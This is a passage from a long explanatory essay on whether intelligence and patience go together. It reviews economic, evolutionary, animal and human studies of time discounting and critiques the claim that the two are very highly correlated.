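These findings concern the shape of the discount curve more than its overall level. People with doubts discounted more than confident people over short delays, but less over long ones. Removing the errors would make someone look more patient about next month and less patient about a date seven years away. In Gabaix and Laibson's basic model, by contrast, better forecasting raises the weight at every delay. Enke and colleagues point out that models of poor foresight can't explain the shrinking questions without reinterpretation, because those questions don't involve the future. The difficulty seems to be combining an amount with a number of steps.

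*Complexity and Time* is compatible with a prediction in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a theoretical paper on why some options are hard to compare. People are usually asked how much money today would be as good as a later payment. If they are instead asked what delay would make the later payment as good as a given amount today, the model predicts that the hyperbolic pattern will reverse, with people overvaluing payments in the near future and undervaluing distant ones. A true discount curve should not reverse when only the question changes. But the paper does not claim that errors explain all hyperbolic discounting.

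When Enke and colleagues postponed both payments by the same four or six months, the implied annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points, as present bias would predict. The equivalent change to the shrinking questions raised the rate by about 4 points, so errors don't account for the fall. But the fall was much smaller than the present bias suggested by the shape of the curve.

### Objections to the experiments

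Most of the published criticism concerns a similar study by Oprea about risk. He compared lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, with riskless "mirrors", such as 10 per cent of $25 for certain. People valued the two similarly, and Oprea concluded that errors explain much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk. A reanalysis on the research blog Data Colada showed that 75 per cent of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The median participant among the other 25 per cent valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries differently, as the standard theory of risk attitudes predicts.

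Data Colada also observed that people who answer at random tend to land near the middle of the scale, so they overvalue poor options and undervalue good ones. This could also affect the study of time. On a list running from $2 to $50, random answers average about $26, whether the $50 has shrunk once, to $48, or 84 times, to $1.62. Careless participants would therefore produce a hyperbolic pattern in both sets of questions, which could account for some of the correlation between them. Their answers would still be errors, as Enke and colleagues claim, but people may make such errors in long surveys and avoid them in important decisions.

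Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated how confused people still were when the main task began, and that his argument did not assume lotteries and mirrors were identical.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used experiments on risk with more than 4,000 people to test both low confidence and look-alike tasks as signs of error. They asked participants who were not fully confident in a risky choice to explain why. The most important reason implied a poor decision in only 22 per cent of cases, and in half of cases it was that the chosen option was risky. With a more precisely worded question about confidence, the share of reasons implying a poor decision rose to 38 per cent.

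They also found that many people mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. In one set of these tasks, people chose the supposedly safe option 64 per cent of the time, when the correct rate was 50 per cent. In a version with a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk, they chose it 56 per cent of the time. In risky tasks the rate was about three quarters with or without the reminder, so with the reminder, people's choices in the two kinds of task were no longer very similar.

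The objection to look-alike tasks probably applies less strongly to time. The instructions for the shrinking questions repeatedly stressed immediate payment, and the main comparison used only the first set of questions each person saw, so people in the shrinking group had not yet seen the delay questions. The objection to confidence ratings is more serious, because someone can reasonably be unsure what $50 in seven years is worth to them. The estimate that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the pattern is therefore less secure than the finding that most of the pattern appears without any delay.

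### What better foresight can't change

An agent may discount the future both because it has a pure time preference and because its forecasts are noisy. If δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, it gives a benefit ten periods away a weight of 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.17. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter raises this weight to 0.28, and perfect foresight raises it to 0.35. Further intelligence doesn't change the weight, because the remaining discount is part of the agent's values.

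More computation may also reduce noise less than the earlier example suggests. Averaging four simulations cuts the variance to a quarter only if their errors are independent. If shared mistaken assumptions give the errors a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5 per cent of its original value, and the weight on a benefit ten periods away rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 rather than 0.8. The participant who defended the chess example also accepted that extra resources would not help with some problems, such as those dominated by chance at the quantum level.

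Clearer foresight can make an agent less willing to wait. Gabaix and Laibson usually assume a prior average of zero, partly because good and bad events are both common, but they also work through a case where it is 1. At α = 0.1, a benefit with a true value of 0.5 seems worth 0.75 from ten periods away, because the agent assumes the benefit is closer to the average. An event with a true value of −1 seems neutral at that distance and pleasant from further away. An agent that saw these events accurately would give up less to reach them.

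An agent with better information may also learn that a reward is unlikely to arrive. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a merchant who learns from experience that a customer is unreliable and reduces the customer's credit. An agent with no time preference would turn down 50 now for 100 in ten years if it thought the 100 was certain. If it worked out that the 100 had only a 40 per cent chance of arriving, it would take the 50, while a less capable agent that missed the risk would wait.

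## Biology: how evolution sets patience and which animals wait

An animal that waits for food risks never getting it, and a merchant reduces an unreliable customer's credit because of a similar risk. If natural selection shaped animals' preferences, they may respond sensibly to such risks without calculating anything. Their patience would then depend on the dangers their ancestors faced.

### How a risk of loss produces discounting

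Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them all first. The hazard rate is the chance that the crows come in the next day, given that they haven't come yet. If it stays at 10 per cent, the berries have a 0.9 chance of lasting one day, 0.81 of lasting two and 0.35 of lasting ten, so 100 calories of berries that ripen in ten days are worth 35 calories on average. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.9 per day would value the berries the same way, so selection should favour blackbirds that behave like one.

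A real blackbird wouldn't know the hazard rate. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that this uncertainty can turn the exponential curve into a hyperbolic one. Suppose the daily risk is either 10 or 50 per cent, and as far as the bird knows, both are equally likely. The berries' average chance of lasting one day is 0.7, so the first day of delay takes 30 per cent off their value. Their chance of lasting ten days is 0.175 and their chance of lasting eleven is 0.157, so the eleventh day takes off only 10 per cent. The later loss is smaller because berries that last ten days are almost certainly on a bush that crows seldom visit.

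Sozou's own version allows any hazard rate λ. As Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, it assumes that low rates are the most likely, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), where k is the average rate. At a known rate λ, a reward survives a delay of t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives:

D(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

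This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, but it doesn't produce the usual reversals. If the berries are still there on the tenth day, the blackbird has learned that crows are rare, and it gives the next day's berries a weight of 0.9, as it would have planned at the start. The bird becomes more patient as it waits, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the opposite happens to people who resolve in January to save for Christmas but spend the money in the summer.

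They explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries contain 100 calories and should ripen on day 5, and the blackberries contain 140 and should ripen on day 10. Judged from the start, each bush has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on each earlier day. With a hazard rate of 0.1, the raspberries are worth about 65 at first and the blackberries 70, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 5, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 93, so it switches. Much of the blackberries' appeal came from the chance that they would ripen early, which has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent.

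The blackbird gains by changing its mind here, but the same urge would be a mistake in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the delays. Dasgupta and Maskin note that pigeons in experiments learn to commit in advance to the patient choice.

### Deriving a human discount rate from reproduction

These models assume that evolution favours animals that get the most food in total. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, object that food matters in evolution only through its effect on reproduction. They also argue that animals should discount later reproduction even when there is no risk of losing it.

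Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, tried to calculate the human discount rate on this basis. He assumed that human preferences had reached an equilibrium, so that no mutation that changed them could spread. People should then be indifferent between two choices that do equally well at passing on their genes. The calculation has four steps:

1. A mother can use a resource now, or save it for her daughter to use a generation later, when the daughter is as old as the mother is now.
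2. At the same age, the two have the same number of children still to expect, so the resource helps the daughter's reproduction as much as it would have helped the mother's.
3. The daughter shares only half of the mother's genes, so to the mother's genes the later benefit is worth half as much.
4. A weight of one half over a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, implies a discount rate of (ln 2)/28.9, or 2.4 per cent a year. Population growth would add to this, but Rogers took the average over prehistory to be about zero.

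Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates. He also calculated that young adults should discount more than their elders, because their fertility is about to decline. A woman of 20 should discount the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year, the following five at 5.0 per cent, and the two five-year periods after that at 1.2 and 0.7 per cent. A benefit to her survival at 40 therefore counts 0.53 times as much as the same benefit at 20. Rogers suggested that heavier discounting by young adults might help explain high crime rates among the young, though many other things could explain them too.

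A shorter life makes little difference to these results. Rogers compared populations with life expectancies of about 20 and 80 years and found almost the same discount curve in both. People in the shorter-lived population are less likely to live to enjoy a later benefit, but that population must also have high fertility to keep its numbers up, which makes the benefit more valuable to those who survive.

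In a comment with the same title, Robson and Szentes (2008) showed that Rogers's figure of 2 per cent does not follow. His first step requires a mother to save for a daughter who will use the savings at the age the mother is now. A woman with a newborn daughter would have to save for 20 years if she is 20, and for 30 years if she is 30. A weight of one half implies a rate of 3.5 per cent over 20 years and 2.3 per cent over 30, so no single interest rate can make both just worthwhile. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, mothers save for children who will use the resource at a younger age than the mother's current one, and save nothing for a daughter who would use it at that same age. The discount rate then depends on how much extra food improves survival at each age, as well as on kinship.

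Robson and Szentes also found that Rogers had treated all children as equally likely to reproduce, although those who receive more from their parents are more likely to do so. Correcting this makes saving more valuable. Robson and Szentes still supported deriving time preference from reproduction. A later model in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) again predicts that younger people may look too impatient and older people too patient.

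### Risks that hit everyone at once

Robson and Samuelson start from the effect of postponing a birth. The parent may die first, and meanwhile everyone else's descendants multiply, so the discount rate should equal the mortality rate plus the population's growth rate. If mortality is 3 per cent a year and growth is 1 per cent, the discount rate is about 4 per cent.

If mortality at every age rises to 5 per cent and births stay the same, the population starts to shrink by about 1 per cent a year. The sum of the mortality rate and the population growth rate is still about 4 per cent. In this model, as in Rogers's, higher mortality does not in itself make a species less patient, although a danger to a particular store of food would still be a reason to eat it now.

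However, the predicted rate is too low for humans. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' annual mortality ranged from 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at age sixty, and that the population barely grew over two million years. Some studies put modern people's discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent.

Robson and Samuelson think that shared disasters such as droughts and epidemics explain part of this gap. Suppose a population grows by 25 per cent in good years and shrinks by 20 per cent in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Its long-run growth is zero, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, but its arithmetic average growth is 2.5 per cent a year. If the bad years kill the same share of every age group, they do not change the relative sizes of competing lineages, so an individual gains nothing from them by postponing a birth. Selection then favours a discount rate equal to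 average mortality plus the average growth of 2.5 per cent, rather than average mortality plus the long-run growth of zero.

This probably can't account for the whole gap. When disasters affect all ages equally, the model's discount rate equals population growth plus mortality in an ordinary year. Modern hunter-gatherer populations often grow by a little over 2 per cent a year. Adding mortality of 1 to 4 per cent gives a rate of 3 to roughly 6 per cent, about half the lowest of those high estimates.

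If disasters affect some ages more than others, the discount rate can also fall as a person gets older. A rate tied to age causes no preference reversals, just as Strotz's taste for birthday champagne caused none, so this decline only resembles present bias. Rogers noted this about his own curve.

The variables in these models are mortality, fertility, population growth, kinship and the risk of losing food, not intelligence. Intelligence could still matter indirectly, for instance if a clever animal hid its food better and so was less likely to lose it. But *Evolution of Impatience* (2015), a paper on evolutionary game theory, treats patience and smartness as separate traits and discusses the problem that evolution may favour patience so strongly that patient agents win out over smart ones.

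### How long animals wait for food

Experimenters usually measure an animal's patience by offering it a choice between a small amount of food now and a larger amount, often three times as much, later. They adjust the delay until the animal chooses the two options equally often. That delay is the animal's wait time. *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026) lists average wait times for 14 species.

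| Species | Average wait (seconds) | Animals tested | Body mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 4.9 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Rat | 10.3 | 21 | 0.39 |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Black lemur | 14.8 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Red-ruffed lemur | 16.6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Black-and-white-ruffed lemur | 17.9 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 24.3 and 38.8 | 12 and 2 | 4.3 |
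| Lowland gorilla | 44.0 | 4 | 121 |
| Orangutan | 49.6 | 8 | 59 |
| Brown capuchin | 21.7 and 81.1 | 12 and 16 | 2.9 |
| Bonobo | 74.4 | 5 | 39 |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 76.0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 122.6 | 5 | 45 |

Chimpanzees waited 25 times as long as pigeons, even though the pigeons' larger reward was six times the smaller one. This suggests that clever animals are more patient, but the samples are tiny, and two studies of capuchins gave averages that differ by a factor of almost four. Waiting time in the table also rises with body mass, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 when repeated tests are averaged. Larger animals tend to have larger brains and longer lives too, so body size, brain size or lifespan could explain the differences in waiting.

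Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, tried to separate the explanations by comparing 13 primate species, accounting for how closely related they are. No reliable measure of intelligence existed for all 13, so he used brain size instead. But body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range size were so strongly correlated with one another (0.91 to 0.98) that he had to combine them into a single measure of size, which predicted how long a species would wait.

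Brain size relative to body size did not predict how long animals waited, and neither did the size of their social groups. This is evidence against a close link between patience and intelligence, but it isn't decisive, because Stevens's data cover only thirteen species and researchers disagree about whether relative or absolute brain size is the better guide to intelligence. If absolute size is better, the data can't separate the effect of brain size from that of body size.

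### Whether waiting for food measures patience

Taken literally, the wait times imply extreme impatience. If an animal that would wait at most 123 seconds for three times as much food discounted exponentially, it would value food an hour away at about one hundred-trillionth of the same food now. Under hyperbolic discounting, the figure would still be less than 2 per cent. Yet Stevens reports that wild chimpanzees hunt for an average of 21 minutes before catching their prey, and sometimes for two hours.

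*Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), described earlier, tested for this problem. The discount rate that its four rhesus monkeys showed in the standard task predicted their foraging poorly, and a monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient in the other. The standard task may therefore be a poor guide to how an animal weighs future rewards in other settings.

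Taking a smaller reward sooner can also be sensible. In the marmoset experiment, the large reward contained 3,900 joules of energy and took 18 seconds to eat, while the small one contained 1,300 and took 8 seconds. If the marmoset has to wait 6 seconds for the large reward, both provide 162.5 joules per second. With a longer delay, a marmoset that could choose again immediately would get more food by always taking the small reward. If a 30-second pause followed every choice, it should wait up to 66 seconds for the large one. Many animals seem to ignore such pauses, perhaps because in the wild they can move on as soon as they finish eating.

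Suter and colleagues add the energy that an animal spends. Their formula for the longest worthwhile delay is:

D* = (Ah₂ − h₁)/(1 − z)

A is the ratio of the two rewards, and h₁ and h₂ are the times needed to eat the large and small ones. The last term, z, is the extra energy the animal spends eating the small reward instead of resting, as a share of the energy in that reward. Large animals use more energy, so z is higher for them and the worthwhile delay is longer. If energy use triples during eating, the model predicts waits of 11 seconds for a black lemur, 49 for a bonobo and 94 for a chimpanzee. The animals actually waited an average of 15, 74 and 123 seconds. Suter and colleagues conclude that large-brained species may wait longer because of their metabolism rather than better cognition.

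The close match depends on doubtful assumptions. If eating only doubles a chimpanzee's energy use, the predicted wait falls from 94 seconds to 18. The calculation also assumes marmoset-sized portions, so the chimpanzee would spend about 1,740 joules eating food that contains 1,300. With portions ten times as large and the same eating times, the predicted wait is 11 seconds. Suter and colleagues accept that their model can't explain how long marmosets and tamarins wait. Their more general point, that an animal that waits longer isn't necessarily choosing better, is stronger.

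### Feeding habits

Marmosets and tamarins are closely related and similar in size, but the marmosets waited almost twice as long. Stevens links this to their diets. Marmosets gnaw tree bark and wait for sap to seep out, while tamarins snatch insects that would otherwise escape. He makes a similar comparison between chimpanzees and bonobos, because chimpanzees hunt much more often.

The difference between the two apes also appeared in a later experiment. *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* (2013) reports that when the delay was one minute, chimpanzees chose a larger, delayed reward in 64 per cent of trials and bonobos in 55 per cent. At two minutes, the figures were 55 and 47 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than the difference in the table suggests. Lemur species also differ in patience. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* (2022),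 all the species tested except sifakas chose the larger reward more often than chance at delays of 15 and 30 seconds.

A few pairs of species that differ in both diet and patience are only suggestive evidence, because it is easy to find a difference in diet after seeing which species waits longer. But the dietary explanation also covers animals that nobody considers clever, such as the praying mantis, which stays motionless for minutes until prey comes within reach. The mantis may not be weighing a later meal against an earlier one, but its behaviour still shows that evolution can produce long waits without much intelligence.

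Humans don't always wait longer than other apes either. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues, who tested the bonobos and chimpanzees in the table, found in 2007 that chimpanzees were more willing than people to wait for food. People may have cared less about the snacks, since a well-fed adult loses little by taking the smaller portion. The result shows that how a species ranks on this test depends on the reward. People will sometimes accept a 25-year delay for a large sum of money, at least when the money is hypothetical, and no animal experiment offers an equivalent choice.

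Birds provide better evidence for a link with intelligence. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (2019) reviewed experiments in which animals could give up waiting at any time. It found that carrion crows, ravens, kea, Goffin's cockatoos and African grey parrots waited about as long as primates. Some of the birds held the first piece of food in their beaks while they waited. These birds are far smaller than apes but solve many of the same kinds of problem, so body size can't explain how long they waited.

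The birds did much better when they were waiting for higher-quality food than when they were waiting for more of it. Most primates have been tested only on waiting for more food, so the comparison between birds and primates is uncertain. Researchers have also mostly tested birds already known for their intelligence. Until a wider range of birds has been given the same tasks, it is hard to tell whether clever species wait longer or whether many birds could wait as long.

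### Brain size and inhibition

In the largest comparison of self-control across species, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave animals from 36 species two tests, neither of which measured waiting. In the first, an experimenter repeatedly hid food under one cup, then moved the food to another cup in full view, and the animal had to avoid going back to the first cup. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. It then saw food inside a transparent cylinder and had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for it.

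Species with larger brains in absolute terms did best on tests of self-control, such as reaching around a cylinder to get food. But reaching around the cylinder gets the animal the same food at almost the same time as reaching straight for it, so an animal could pass without caring about the next minute. The tests measure inhibitory control, which is only weakly related to discounting in people. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, complains of a "terminological morass" because researchers use "self-control" to mean several different things.

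*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) points out that MacLean's group found a link between self-control and brain size only in monkeys and apes, with no significant correlation in other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to score above chance on the cup test.

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* (2016) reports that these three species matched great apes at inhibition. Parrots can wait a long time for food but did poorly on the cylinder test. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) discusses whether the test is a poor measure of inhibition. If the test is sound, an animal can be good at waiting and bad at inhibition, which makes MacLean's results even weaker evidence about patience.

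### Individuals of the same species

Comparing members of one species avoids most of the problems with body size and diet. Suter and colleagues cite evidence that individual animals that wait longer tend to do better on tests of general intelligence and reversal learning, in which the animal must notice that the rewarded option has changed. Michael Beran and William Hopkins found that chimpanzees that waited longer tended to score higher on general intelligence. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish that waited longer were better learners, and later reported a link between waiting and general intelligence in Eurasian jays.

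The pattern appears in animals as different as apes and cuttlefish, and this is the most direct support for the 2010 claim. But an animal that learns quickly may also learn the rules of a waiting task quickly, including that the better food does arrive. It would then wait longer because it trusts the experimenter more, even if it cares no more about later food than others do. An animal that is calm around people or strongly motivated by food might also do well on every test.

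Time preferences can look different in natural behaviour. Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later, but *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* (2014) found no evidence that they take account of when they will be able to eat it. This null result covers only one kind of choice, so it doesn't show that jays ignore the future, but it is another sign that patience in one setting may not carry over to another.

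### The claim of a very high correlation

The forum commenter was right that some clever animals are unusually patient, but "very high correlation" is much too strong. In comparisons between species, the only high correlation is between patience and body size, and nobody has measured intelligence and discounting on common scales across a wide range of animals. The results for birds suggest that size is not the whole explanation, and studies of individuals suggest that intelligence and patience are linked within some species, though not necessarily strongly.

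The claim that intelligence makes animals more patient is weaker still. A long life could favour both intelligence and patience, because it gives an animal more time to benefit from what it learns and more chances to collect delayed rewards. A way of feeding that requires both skill and waiting, such as hunting monkeys, could also favour both. In either case, making an animal cleverer would not necessarily make it more patient.

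These causes also give little reason to expect the same correlation in machines. Rogers's factor of one half depends on sexual reproduction, and he notes that it would disappear if offspring were genetically identical to their parents. An AI system has no fertility that declines with age, and it did not evolve from animals that waited for sap. It may still face a hazard rate if its developers are likely to replace it.

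## Studies of people: cognitive ability and patience

Researchers have tested the link between intelligence and patience far more often in people than in any other species. Unlike other animals, people can answer questions about sums of money and delays of several years. Researchers usually measure intelligence as general cognitive ability, which is what different mental tests have in common. Someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be good at completing patterns and remembering lists, so a single score can summarise all three.

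### The size of the correlation

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined the results of 24 studies. The average correlation between intelligence and discounting was −0.23, so more intelligent people tended to be more patient. The two traits share about 5 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). If both follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the more patient one about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a correlation of 0.9, which would justify the forum commenter's "very high", the figure would be 86 per cent.

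The true correlation is probably a little stronger than 0.23, because tests of discounting are unreliable. Keidel and colleagues report that when the same people take such a test twice, their two scores correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8. Correcting for this raises the correlation to between 0.26 and 0.33, or 7 to 11 per cent of the variation. Even the uncorrected 0.23 is large for this field. In a study of 5,888 people that Keidel and colleagues cite, no major personality trait correlated with discounting above 0.10.

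But the average may not apply to ordinary adults. Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020), in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, point out that more than half of the 24 studies tested children, and only three of the others avoided special groups such as drug users and psychiatric patients. Only one of those three found a significant link, so Yeh and her co-authors used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping study whose participants had taken 11 mental tests and answered hypothetical questions about money.

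Several other studies have tested adults outside the clinic. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues studied trainee drivers at an American trucking company (*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, 2009). Dohmen, Falk and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of Germans at home (*Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, 2009). Boyle, Yu and colleagues reported on a Chicago study of older people without dementia (*Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons*, 2012). Basile and Toplak's study, the smallest, tested university students (*Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, 2015). In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher ability were more patient.

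| Study | Participants | Later payment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 1,206 adults aged 22 to 37 | $200 or $40,000, in up to 10 years | 0.21 and 0.25 |
| Burks and colleagues | 1,066 trainee drivers | $80, in up to 30 days | 0.13 and 0.14 |
| Dohmen and colleagues | 500 German adults | More than €100, in a year | 0.12 |
| Boyle and colleagues | 388 people with an average age of 83 | $10.75 to $30, in a month | 0.12 |
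| Basile and Toplak | 99 students | $100 or $10,000, in up to 25 years | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The correlations all run in the same direction, but those in the German and trucking studies are only about half the average that Shamosh and Gray found. In both studies, the researchers paid real money, but only to participants chosen by lot. Each German participant had a one in seven chance, and the trucking researchers paid two people from each group of 20 to 30. Shamosh and Gray had already noticed that the link was weaker when payment depended on chance. It was no weaker when all the rewards were real, so the explanation can't be that clever people merely give sensible-sounding answers to hypothetical questions. Perhaps a lottery brings in attitudes to risk, which obscure attitudes to time.

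The quality of the ability test also affects the correlations. The drivers' figures come from a single test, in which they completed visual patterns. When Burks and colleagues combined it with tests of numeracy and planning, the correlations rose to about 0.20. The German study used two 90-second tests.

The pattern also extends beyond rich countries. In surveys of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who rated themselves better at mathematics were, on average, more patient than others in the same country. The difference was small, at 0.028 standard deviations of patience for each point on the 0-to-10 self-rating scale, but self-ratings are a poor substitute for a mathematics test.

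### Money, trust and arithmetic

Someone whose rent is due tomorrow may take $100 now over $200 next month without being impatient by nature. If poverty also goes with worse schooling and lower test scores, poverty could produce a correlation between ability and measured patience. Yeh and colleagues checked this by adjusting for income and education, which lowered the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.12 among the mental tests that were related to discounting.

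The German interviewers asked more directly whether the person could find €1,000 within two weeks to meet an unexpected bill. The link between ability and patience weakened only slightly after adjustment for the answer, income and education. The link among older people in Chicago also remained after adjustment for income, education and illness. Lack of money therefore seems to account for part of the correlation but not most of it.

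Adjusting for education may also remove too much. If intelligent people become more patient partly because they spend longer at school, the adjustment hides that part of intelligence's effect. Patient people may also choose to stay at school, in which case the adjustment compares people already sorted by patience. The adjusted figure of 0.12 is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth than the unadjusted 0.18.

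Participants who doubt that a later payment will arrive have a good reason to take the earlier one, so clever participants might seem more patient only because they are more trusting. Dohmen and colleagues designed their experiment to guard against this. Every winner received a cheque by post shortly after the interview, but those who had chosen the later payment could not cash theirs for 12 months. Distrust of the researchers should therefore have reduced the appeal of both options about equally. A well-known polling company ran the interviews, and no interviewer reported that anyone had worried about payment.

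Skill at arithmetic is harder to rule out as an explanation. The economist Shane Frederick invented a test of three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) reported that scores on this test predicted choices about time and risk, sometimes so strongly that the preferences themselves seemed to be expressions of ability. He meant the test to measure whether people stop to check their first thought. But *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* (2015) points out that the problems also require some skill with numbers, which could be what predicts better decisions.

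The other studies show that the correlation doesn't depend on including arithmetic in the ability test. In one of the German tests, people matched symbols to digits, and in the other they named as many animals as they could. In the Connectome data, vocabulary correlated most strongly with patience (0.25 and 0.27 for the two amounts).

Arithmetic could still help people answer the questions about money. Someone who works out that €120 in a year is a 20 per cent return may compare it with a savings account and decide to wait. As explained earlier, a person who can borrow at a lower rate should wait for the €120 however impatient they are. About 37 per cent of the German participants said they had thought about interest rates. These people had higher test scores and made more patient choices. Among people who gave the same answer about interest rates, those with higher ability were still more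 patient, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

Basile and Toplak separately scored students on questions where waiting would earn at least 40 per cent a year in simple interest, an offer almost anyone should accept. Students got a point each time they chose to wait. On average, they took the sooner payment 28 per cent of the time. The correlation between this score and intelligence was 0.27, the same as for the main measure of discounting. At least part of what these studies measure as patience may therefore be skill at recognising a good investment.

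### Careless answers

People who answer at random can also look impatient. The truck drivers chose between $80 later and an earlier payment of $45 to $75. Someone who picked an amount in that range at random would seem, on average, to value $80 a few weeks away at about $60, which is extreme impatience. If people with low scores answer carelessly more often, they may look less patient as a group even if they value later money as much as others do.

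Burks and colleagues argued that mistakes could not explain their result, because they would make low scorers' answers more scattered without pushing them in one direction, just as people who are bad at addition don't consistently get totals that are too high. But this is true only if careful answers would fall around the middle of the list. If most careful people would wait even when the earlier payment was $70, random answers can only make the group look less patient.

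The drivers' data suggest that carelessness explains some of the link between IQ and patience, but not much. Drivers in the top quarter for IQ were about 15 percentage points more likely than those in the bottom quarter to make consistent choices about time. Inconsistent drivers also appeared to have more present bias. Allowing for consistency reduces the correlation between IQ and β, which measures present bias, from 0.14 to about 0.11. The correlation with δ, which measures longer-run patience, falls from 0.13 to about 0.12. Consistency is only a rough measure of care, since someone who ticks the same column all the way down without reading the questions can still look consistent.

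Dohmen's team found that ability was more closely related to willingness to take risks (0.23) than to patience. But *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), which combined 30 studies, found no credible link between ability and attitudes to risk. People with lower ability made more errors, and in most of the tasks random choices look like a taste for risk. The link between ability and patience could also disappear if the studies shared a design that made errors look like impatience.

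The Chicago study allows a better check because Boyle and colleagues published the answers to each question. Everyone chose between $10 immediately and a larger payment in a month. The table shows how many people in the top and bottom quarters for cognitive ability chose to wait.

| Payment in a month | Top quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $10.75 | 23% | 23% |
| $12.50 | 53% | 45% |
| $13.50 | 69% | 43% |
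| $15.00 | 75% | 61% |
| $17.50 | 82% | 70% |
| $20.00 | 90% | 76% |
| $30.00 | 95% | 88% |

If the two groups had the same preferences but the bottom quarter had sometimes chosen at random between the two payments, each of the bottom quarter's percentages would have been pulled towards 50. That could explain why only 88 per cent of them waited for $30, but not why only 43 per cent waited for $13.50, because random choices could not bring the top quarter's 69 per cent below 50. Random choices should also have made the bottom quarter more willing than the top quarter to wait for $10.75, but the two groups were equally willing. Each group had only about 97 people, so any one of these figures could be several points out. Taken together, though, they suggest that low scorers leaned towards the immediate payment and were not merely careless.

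This doesn't show that the low scorers cared less about the future. Errors can be biased in one direction, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where noisy forecasts make every distant benefit seem smaller. Burks and colleagues proposed a similar explanation. They assumed that people see the value of a simple option, such as $10 now, more clearly than that of a complicated one, such as $10 in two weeks, and that they dislike options they can't see clearly. If less able people see complicated options less clearly, they will take the money now more often, which would be as-if discounting, as defined earlier.

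### Self-control, memory and planning

There is poor evidence for the common explanation that intelligent people are more patient because they have better self-control. In the Connectome data, scores on a test of inhibitory control were almost uncorrelated with discounting (0.02 and 0.04), and so was conscientiousness, the personality trait closest to self-discipline. Self-control should matter most when one of the payments is available immediately, so if it explained the link, intelligence should be related mainly to β. Among the truck drivers, intelligence was related about equally to β and δ.

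Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, is another possible explanation for the link between intelligence and patience. A person comparing two payments has to keep the later one in mind while tempted by the earlier one. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, gave 103 adults tests of intelligence, working memory and discounting, and scanned their brains during a memory task. People with better working memory discounted less, but memory scores did not help predict patience once the researchers accounted for general ability. Activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to combine different kinds of information, correlated with both intelligence (0.26) and discounting (−0.40). This activity statistically accounted for part of the link between intelligence and discounting.

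The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that this brain area makes people patient. The study measured brain activity, intelligence and choices in the same people but didn't manipulate any of the three, so something else could have influenced them all. Boyle and colleagues found no relationship between working memory and discounting in older people, although their questions were simpler and may have required less memory.

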